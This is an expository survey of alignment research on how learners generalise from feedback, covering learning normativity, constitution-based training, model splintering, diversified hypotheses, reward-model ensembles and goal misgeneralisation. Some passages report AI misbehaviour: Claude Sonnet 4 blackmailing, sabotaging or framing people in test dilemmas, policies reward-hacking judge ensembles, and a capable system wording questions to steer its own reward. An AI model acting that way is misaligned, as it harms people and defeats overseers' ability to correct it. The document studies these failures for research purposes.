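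To control risk, Demski suggests drawing new learners only from those close to the current one. This also requires a measure of similarity, one under which close learners are safe. Two learners might answer almost every question identically even though one of them prefers successors with the opposite values. Demski considers comparing the successors' answers as well, then those of the successors' successors. Each added comparison makes a catastrophe less likely but also makes suitable learners harder to sample.

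Jérémy, who reviewed *Learning Normativity* with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman in 2021, raises the same problem about Occam's razor. If every level uses the razor, something still has to give feedback on how the system applies it. A single level that accepts feedback about itself would stop the regress, but according to the review, the result would depend heavily on the system's starting prior. Two such systems might examine themselves and reach different conclusions.

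In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski accepts that some assumptions are unavoidable but argues that a loss function assumes far more than its author intends. The author means that good outcomes lie roughly in some direction, but an optimiser treats the function as an exact target. Demski would start from assumptions that feedback can revise. The objection therefore refutes only the claim that a system could learn its basis from nothing, which Demski doesn't make. A serious practical difficulty remains, because some starting assumptions block the feedback that would correct them, as when the length learners favour other length learners.

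### Whether people can give the feedback

Rohin Shah, who reviewed both of Demski's proposals in a newsletter on AI alignment, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels. When people think abstractly, they often miss points that would be obvious in a concrete case. Most people can say which of two answers is better, but few could say how a system should learn to learn to interpret such comparisons. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah asked why a system should be able to handle feedback at the sixth level if nobody can give any.

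Demski replied that the system should accept such feedback without depending on it. Much useful advice, such as how to reason about uncertainty, applies to every level. Where people get confused, the system should estimate what they would say if they had more working memory, instead of copying their confusion. But people would have to teach it to do this through feedback they can give, so the reply depends on lessons carrying over between levels, which is already in doubt under the regress objection.

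Shah also saw a dilemma about the order of feedback. If early feedback shapes how the system reads later feedback, a bad start could become permanent, but if the order makes no difference, it is hard to see how the system's reading could improve. Demski's solution is to restart training whenever new feedback arrives. The first round takes all the feedback literally, including the newest, and later rounds reinterpret all of it. Someone who notices a learner ignoring corrections can then give feedback that rules out that kind of learner in the first round. Demski admits that constant retraining would be impractical, and Shah still did not see what would stop the first round from locking in a bad reading.

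Shah thinks a simpler approach might be good enough. Engineers could train a network with the Boltzmann model, and the network might still interpret instructions sensibly. They could also restrict it to approved situations and improve the method as systems become more capable. Demski expects any fixed way of reading feedback to fail in a sufficiently powerful system. Shah also expects any fixed way to fail eventually, so they disagree mostly about how far ahead to plan.

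### Reading feedback as a message

In a comment on *Learning Normativity*, Wentworth suggested starting instead from what he calls a communication prior, under which the system assumes that somebody chose the feedback to lead it to the right conclusion. He compares this to Codenames, a game in which one clue has to point to several words. "Blue" could mean sky and sapphire or sky and water, but a player who meant the second pair would probably have said "weather". Similarly, someone who deliberately shows the system a short correct answer beating a long wrong one probably means that length shouldn't matter. A learner that treated this as one random comparison among thousands would hardly change its weights.

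The system needs a rough model of how people expect it to react to their messages. Demski objected that building in such a model would prevent the system from ever getting beyond it. Wentworth had suggested that the system could avoid this by treating its own source code as another message, which its author might have got wrong. But he largely accepted the criticism and said there was essentially no theory of how a system could get beyond its first model of communication.

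### Training on principles and reasons

Nobody in these debates tested their scheme on a large model. The closest current practice is to train a model on written principles and the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic says the document directly shapes the models' behaviour and is the final authority on the character it wants them to have. The basis for generalising then comes partly from what people write, although those people are the company's own staff.

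In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons affect what a model does in situations it was not trained on. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of it on different data and measured how often each copy took the harmful action, averaged over the three scenarios.

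| Added training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

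The advice data are the best evidence that what the model learned carried over to a different kind of situation. In those conversations the model advises a user who has to decide what to do, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. To make the data, Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewrite, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, so discussing dilemmas did little on its own.

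In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to resemble the tests. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Examples of good behaviour alone seem to generalise less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

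These results support the idea that people can teach part of the basis by explaining themselves. They don't isolate the effect of the reasons, though. The instructions that produced more ethical reasoning also told the model to be honest, open and deferential to people, and the rewriting could have improved the replies in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work. The model also wrote its reasons as explanations for the user, and they may not match the computation behind its choice.

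A mild form of the regress appears here too. A model can learn from a written principle only through its existing understanding of the words, and in these experiments Claude's reading of the constitution produced the data that trained the next version. Errors in that reading can therefore pass from one version to the next. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar problem when they used an existing preference model to pick the best examples of good behaviour. The resulting training worked even worse than the 15% version. They attribute this to the preference model's poor judgment of what good behaviour looked like in these dilemmas.

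## The case for keeping several generalisations open

A single basis for generalising could come from designers, pretraining or human feedback. A learner could instead keep several generalisations that fit its feedback and look for cases where they differ. In those cases, it would ask someone or choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. It wouldn't have to pick the right generalisation at the start, but the right one would have to be among those it keeps.

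### When a concept divides

Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering. Many everyday concepts bundle together properties that usually occur together, and a concept splinters when new situations or finer distinctions separate those properties. Honour, for example, once seemed to be one thing, though it covered reputation, chastity and personal integrity. A machine built in Homer's time to increase people's honour would have no single way to carry out that instruction today. The proposed remedy is concept extrapolation, which Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe in *CoinRun* as extending learned features and concepts safely to new environments.

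In Armstrong's formal version, a model M = (F, E, Q) consists of a set of features F, the environments E where it applies, and a probability distribution Q that predicts some features from others. A refinement of M covers the same environments at least as well, often with extra features. A map q turns each finer description back into a coarse one by dropping the extra detail. If R is a reward on the coarse model, a refactoring R* is a reward on the finer model that agrees with it wherever q applies:

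R*(e) = R(q(e)).

The refinement splinters R if there is no single natural refactoring, where "natural" roughly means simple to define from the new features.

Armstrong's example is a system that talks to people, who then click a button to say whether they were happy with the conversation. A happy click earns a reward of 1. Later the system learns to recognise smiles. Suppose that in the training data the people who clicked "happy" were exactly the people who smiled. The data would then fit a reward based on the click, the smile, any weighted average of the two, or even "twice the smile minus the click". For someone who smiles but leaves before clicking, the click gives 0, the smile gives 1, an average gives something in between, and "twice the smile minus the click" gives 2.

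Such differences matter only if they affect what the system should do. Armstrong therefore gives each candidate reward r a weight f(r), which is larger the better r fits the training data and the simpler it is. With m(r) for the highest expected reward a system could get by pursuing r alone,

splintering = sum of f(r) × m(r) − m(sum of f(r) × r).

Suppose the click and the smile each have a weight of one half. A pleasant chat makes 90% of people smile and 50% click, while nagging makes 30% smile and 90% click. A system that pursued either reward alone could reach 0.9. The highest average of the two rewards is 0.7, from chatting, so the splintering is the difference, 0.2. If some third approach got 90% on both, the splintering would be zero, and the system could reach 0.9 without determining which reward was right.

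The definition depends heavily on the word "natural". Without a preference for simple rules, every reward would splinter, because someone can always invent a variant with an arbitrary exception, as with "grue". One such variant would reward smiles except on one particular Tuesday. But some odd exceptions are correct. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory robot that sorts red cubes from blue eggs, and a manager who keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave those two alone, although it can't tell this from their colour or shape.

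Armstrong also warns that the learner should compare each new extension with the original training data, not with its own previous extension. If the system had served thousands of people while it could detect only clicks, its records would make clicks look like the obvious reward, even though nobody had told it to prefer clicks to smiles.

### Training hypotheses to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed an algorithm for classifiers, DivDis, that finds rival generalisations on purpose. In their running example, the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads:

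1. Each head learns to label the training photos correctly.
2. At the same time, the heads label unlabelled photos from the new setting, and training penalises any statistical dependence between their answers.
3. The system picks the new photos on which the heads differ most and asks a person to label them.
4. It keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

The training loss is

errors on the training photos + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × imbalance.

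Mutual information is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the new photos, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree on half of them, and their mutual information is zero. Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information rather than reward disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree everywhere while using the same feature. The imbalance term penalises a head for giving nearly every new photo the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

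In one test, the training photos showed only water birds over water and land birds over land. With two heads and 16 extra labels, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% when combined in the usual way, and 36.0% when the extra labels were used to choose between them. The labels presumably helped so little because both networks had learned to go by the background. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the next-best method. It did worse on celebrity faces, reaching 55.0% on the hardest group, while a rival method reached 81.1% when its settings could be tuned with labels for every group.

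Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that such methods still depend on a good basis. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, which looks for a second rule that contradicts the first on every unlabelled case. D-BAT worked best when the right and wrong rules always conflicted in the unlabelled data, and DivDis when they conflicted half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from the best mix. Choosing the second-best network design or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. By changing only the unlabelled data, Benoit and colleagues could switch which of two network designs generalised correctly and which did no better than chance.

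They assumed that someone would always pick the best hypothesis found, so these losses came from the search for hypotheses. Searching for more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. If the right rule is not among the hypotheses, extra labels cannot help anyone select it.

### Rival rewards in a video game

Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and lava, and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had reported that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end tend to run there even when it is elsewhere, and so miss it.

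The new agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. Another version trained on a single reward, which a person chose after looking at one typical image for each. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

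| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

They describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement, but that figure compares the two agents' gains over a policy of always moving right (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). In absolute terms, the new agent got the coin in about 72 levels out of 100, compared with 59 for the standard agent. Its behaviour did improve, though, since it turned back for a coin that the standard agent ignored.

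ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it produced two rewards that included the right one. The result also comes from a single game with two obvious candidate rewards. Like DivDis, ACE needed examples of the new situation before the agent had to perform in it, and a system facing a rare emergency for the first time has none.

### Questions about neglected features

A learner can also look for gaps in what people taught it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee, carefully keeping the mug away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. The standard method treats the demonstrations as equally informative about every feature, so it starts with a misleading belief about distance from people and uses its first questions to correct that belief.

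The method sorts the features into three groups before asking any questions. A test based on how features vary in the demonstrations identifies the neglected ones, and a language model judges which are irrelevant to the task.

| Feature | Example | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | What the demonstrations suggest |
| Neglected | Distance to a person | No preference for any value |
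| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Close to zero |

The robot then shows the person pairs of movements, and the person chooses the better one in each pair. Each time, the robot picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty is about the neglected features, the pairs tend to differ in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about.

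In simulations with 10 demonstrations, Merker and colleagues compared how well rewards learned by the new method and the standard one picked out good movements. Across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the new method did better by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, in one combination after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study tested the questions and not the detection of gaps. In the simulations, when the method mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded what it had learned and needed more questions to recover.

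The explanations had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because answers about that feature alone give no information about how to balance it against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem, and one was unsure how much priority to give the feature.

### Blind spots that the hypotheses share

Merker and colleagues assume that someone supplies a list of candidate features. DivDis and ACE need no such list, but they can keep only generalisations that their networks can learn. Keeping several generalisations offers little protection if they all have the same fault.

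The best evidence of how serious this is comes from research on reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, with different random starting weights and different samples from the same body of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, changing only the random seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

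The models were almost equally accurate on new cases like those in training. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in which answer they rated best. When two models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers.

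Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose among candidate summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original system.

| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90% |

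Different pretraining runs therefore lead to somewhat different generalisations, even from identical preference data. But some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to score well with the ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers. Measuring disagreement would not have exposed these errors, because the members agreed.

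The members had the same design and learned from the same text, so a more varied ensemble might do better. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems, rewarding it with the average judgment of four models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but after long training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. One of the four judges was the model in training, so this was not an ideal test of independent judges.

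*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical case for ensembles. It proves that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one, gains on the first carry over to the second, and it derives how fast averaging helps. How close the average can get depends on how much error the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this with a standard formula. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

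variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, averaging five of them reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 50.5%. Adding more judges never reduces it below 50%, which is what two independent judges would achieve.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge gives a flattering answer 9 points, the answer may be worth 9, or it may be worth 3 and every judge may have overrated it by 6. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions. A program can check a sum, but most questions about what people value have no comparable check.

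DivDis is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary ensemble, because it trains its heads to differ rather than leaving their differences to chance. It can therefore recover a feature that independently trained networks would all have missed, but not one that its own network fails to represent or that never varies separately in the unlabelled data.

### What a question costs

Even a well-chosen question takes someone's time. In the example of clicks and smiles, if the weights are probabilities, the expected reward is 0.9 when the system acts on the right reward function and 0.7 when it acts on the average. A perfect answer therefore raises the expected reward by 0.2, which equals the splintering, and the system should ask only if the loss from the interruption is smaller than that.

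Merker and colleagues compared the effort of answering questions with that of correcting a robot's arm by hand, which 12 other people had done in an earlier study. Answering was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard questionnaire). Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The learner also wastes questions if it looks for gaps in the wrong places. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons by the uncertainty of a reward-model ensemble worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because the ensemble's members shared a pretrained model.

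Armstrong raises a harder problem for very capable systems. If a system can predict that one wording of a question will lead people to endorse one reward and another wording a different reward, it is in effect choosing its own reward. He suggests training it on questions labelled as manipulative or honest, but concedes that a sufficiently capable system could predict and steer those labels too. It would then have to rely on its own judgment, with extra caution.

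Some questions may not have an answer yet. Armstrong asks whether people who can't form new memories could be truly happy, and thinks people would have to decide this rather than discover it. A system that treated each reply as evidence of a settled preference would not be helped by asking more often.

### Caution without a common scale

When nobody can answer, the system still has to do something, and refusing to act can also do harm. The prudent CoinRun agent could average its rewards because it could reach both the coin and the end of the level. If the candidates include a reward and its exact negative, like the sensible and upside-down explanations of the woman's alarm clock, averaging gives every option a score of zero, so the learner has to rule out some candidates before caution can help.

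A more cautious rule judges each option by the lowest score that any candidate gives it. Armstrong suggests a smoothed version of this rule as a starting point. With reward models, the lowest score can be meaningless, because only differences between a model's scores matter and its zero point is arbitrary. Suppose model A favours a short correct answer and model B a long wrong one:

| Score | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer |
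|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 |
| Lowest of the two | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest, after adding 10 to model B's scores | 4 | 1 |
| Lowest, after adding 10 to model A's scores | 1 | 4 |

The cautious choice thus depends on a constant that has no meaning. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This gives the models a common zero point but not a common unit. If model B's scores were twice as spread out as model A's, the average would favour the long wrong answer. Afrin and Shihab therefore use separate calibration data to convert every judge's scores to a common scale, and warn that ranking the answers is not enough. A common scale for candidate values would require agreement on trade-offs, such as how much honesty to give up for a given amount of kindness, and the candidates often differ on those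 trade-offs.

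## What decides which feature a trained agent pursues

Whether people can choose, teach or revise a basis for generalising depends on what determines that basis in practice. If the training data determines it, better examples should be enough to correct it. If the network's architecture matters more, the same examples could lead to different goals in different networks. The order of training may matter too, because what a system learns first could limit what later feedback can teach it. Researchers have studied these influences in small agents that play simple video games or navigate mazes. Training one can take less than an hour, so a single study can compare hundreds.

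### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The best-known case is the CoinRun agent, which trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end and missed it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes similar failures in other games. One agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

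The rewards in training were correct in every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that term only when a system could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation but behaves as if it had a different one. The term doesn't cover an agent that gets stuck because someone has turned its view upside down.

In one of their examples, Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by choosing from lists. Each time, she takes a non-stop night flight because all the others have a stop. She would rather fly cheaply and by day, but her choices also fit a reward that favours expensive night flights. An assistant that learns this reward can book the worst flight on a new list.

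### How many telling cases are enough

In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm. Their agents also ran past the coin at first, but learned to collect it anywhere once its position in training varied over the last 20% of the level. The cheese agent was harder to change, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around that corner.

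A learner can also have the relevant evidence and make little use of it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but never earned a reward. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

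Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that ignores the cheese and always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels, or 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this agent. Their first theorem shows that such an agent exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average reward. It does not show how likely training is to produce one, which depends on the learner's inductive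 bias.

They propose training for minimax regret instead. Another program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the agent trains on those. Against the agent that always goes to the corner, the adversary would pick only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the average loss could rise from 0.01 to as much as 1. They prove in their second theorem that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will also be within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

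Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one from 0.001% to 10%. When levels came up at random, as in ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the mazes until the share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods generally needed a smaller share. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods learned the right goal at 1%. The most advanced of them succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero that was tested.

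That version relied on a separate algorithm that solved each maze and supplied the highest reward an agent could earn there. Real tasks rarely come with such an algorithm. When the method instead estimated the highest reward from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. The estimates were unreliable because high rewards in the distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance. If there were no distinguishing levels to begin with, the adversary helped only if it could edit a level into one.

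Minimax regret also requires a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. In preference learning, someone would have to reliably judge exactly the unusual cases that earlier feedback missed. Armstrong and colleagues gave their CoinRun agent two rival rewards, and even that agent did best when a person chose between them.

### Why a network may settle for the simpler rule

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that data affect generalisation by shaping the structure that forms inside a network. Simple linear networks with several layers learn first, and most robustly, the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. This resembles the correct-and-long example, where the learner relied more on length because length varied more.

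They also use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, to explain why a learner might prefer a simple rule to a more accurate one. The theory compares groups of similar networks by how probable each group is after n training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the comparison is

log odds of the simple rule = (λ_complex − λ_simple) × log n − n × (loss_simple − loss_complex).

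Here λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of a rule. It is lower when many slightly different settings of the network's weights implement the rule about equally well.

To apply this to the mazes with invented numbers, suppose the simple rule is "go to the corner" and the complex one is "go to the cheese", whose λ is 5 higher. Suppose also that the corner rule adds 1 to the loss on each distinguishing example and nothing on the others. If 1% of examples are distinguishing, the theory favours the corner rule until there are about 4,200 examples. If 10% are, it switches to the cheese rule after about 280. If none are, the corner rule's advantage grows with more data.

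These results are about Bayesian inference, which considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas ordinary training follows one path through them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but say the theory has been a useful guide to how real networks develop. In this theory, a rule's complexity depends on both the data and the network that has to represent the rule.

### The same training with a different result

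The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Both learn from the same levels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to these values. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the actor and critic had learned different goals, both of them wrong.

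Another experiment in that paper seemed to show that agents prefer colour to shape. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time.

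With redrawn objects and a simpler maze, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same 100 agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the levels they trained on.

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. An agent could therefore learn to find the yellow line through either grid, and the reward didn't favour one over the other. An agent that relied on the red grid would detect the yellow gem more readily than a green line, while one that relied on the green grid could detect both and go for the line, the familiar shape. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted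 for 56% of the variation in how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The apparent general preference for colour was therefore partly an arbitrary choice of grid.

Some chance outcomes are rare. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one navigated well and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it.

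### Early goals persist and block later ones

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the order of training matters. Their agents learned to reach an object in a maze. The 12 possible objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of each then trained on a second object, which was always red or black, giving 96 more agents. The main analysis used these 108 agents. For the modelling, Brown and Young added agents whose mazes also contained a worthless distractor, for a total of 298.

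To measure what an agent had come to value, the researchers put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 pairs, and gave each agent 100 tries at each pair. They scored each object with the Bradley-Terry formula, which engineers also use to score chatbot answers. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences about choices that their training had never rewarded or punished.

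On average, shape influenced which goal agents pursued more than colour did. Agents trained on a cross were especially likely to pursue other crosses. Black had the least influence of any feature. The maze walls were also black, which may have made the colour a poor guide to where the goal was.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Agents that had trained on a wider range of features pursued more kinds of object.

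When an agent trained on two goals in turn, the features they shared blocked learning about new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. As a result, reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably, though Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

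### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the list of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million parameters of an agent's network with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for every other feature. The object's value is

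V = φ · Sw,

where S is a matrix, the same for all agents, that controls how readily training changes the value of each feature. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

P = exp(V) / (1 + exp(V)).

The simulation adjusts w in the direction that raises P fastest, with a bonus for randomness of strength τ. The bonus stops V from growing forever, and the value of the goal settles at 1/τ. If all values start at zero, any other object φ′ then ends up with the value

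V′ = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The matrix SSᵀ, which is S multiplied by its transpose, therefore acts as a measure of similarity. Training on one goal raises the value of other objects in proportion to how similar they are to that goal.

Suppose one number represents the goal's shape and another its colour, and S = diag(2, 1), with 2 for shape, 1 for colour and no interaction between them. Then SSᵀ = diag(4, 1), and the goal's similarity to itself is 4 + 1 = 5. An object that shares only the goal's shape has a similarity of 4, so it gets 4/5 of the trained value, while one that shares only its colour gets 1/5. The calculation is the same as in the correct-and-long example, with shape in place of length.

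The matrix that Brown and Young fitted to their data gives these strengths on its diagonal:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Colour sometimes outweighs shape, since red and blue are both stronger than diamond. Under the formula for V′ with the full matrix, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the trained value and a red plus 29%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% and a red plus 73%. (The fitted values start slightly below zero, which changes these figures but not which object has the higher value.) The real agents behaved the same way. The one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

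The method also explains persistence and blocking. Each stage changes only what is needed to bring the current goal up to its full value. Suppose that value is 1, all features are equally strong and none affects another:

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
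| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, red is already worth 0.5, so a red cross starts halfway to its full value. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and cross, so the cross ends up with 0.25, half of what it would have had without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, where a signal that already predicts food can keep an animal from learning about a second signal presented with it. A classic model of such learning inspired the method.

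Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones. The error in this table measures how far the predicted choices are from the real ones, and the accuracy again leaves out near-ties.

| Model | Error | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Same, but ignoring the order of training | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
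| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

An agent's earlier training clearly matters, but a model that ignores the order of training does nearly as well as one that includes it. One reason may be that the two goals share no feature in half of the 96 two-stage cases without distractors, and in those cases the method predicts that order has little effect. The gap between the models was wider when Brown and Young fitted them only to agents with one training stage and used them to predict those with two (0.185 against 0.202). Even so, these experiments are better evidence that early goals persist than that their order matters.

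### Whether the architecture causes the shape bias

Brown and Young attribute the bias towards shape to their agents' convolutional network, a common design for processing images. Earlier studies had found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape. But all 298 agents had the same architecture and learned with the same algorithm, so the experiment could not show whether a different network would have had the same bias. The agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line seemed to favour colour, though it also had a convolutional network.

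The images could account for some of the bias. Each object was only 16 pixels wide, and a cross may be easier to recognise at that size than a diamond. Each agent also had only one random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but less so for single cases such as the red diamond. Using many combinations also can't correct for anything that all the agents had in common, such as how the objects were drawn.

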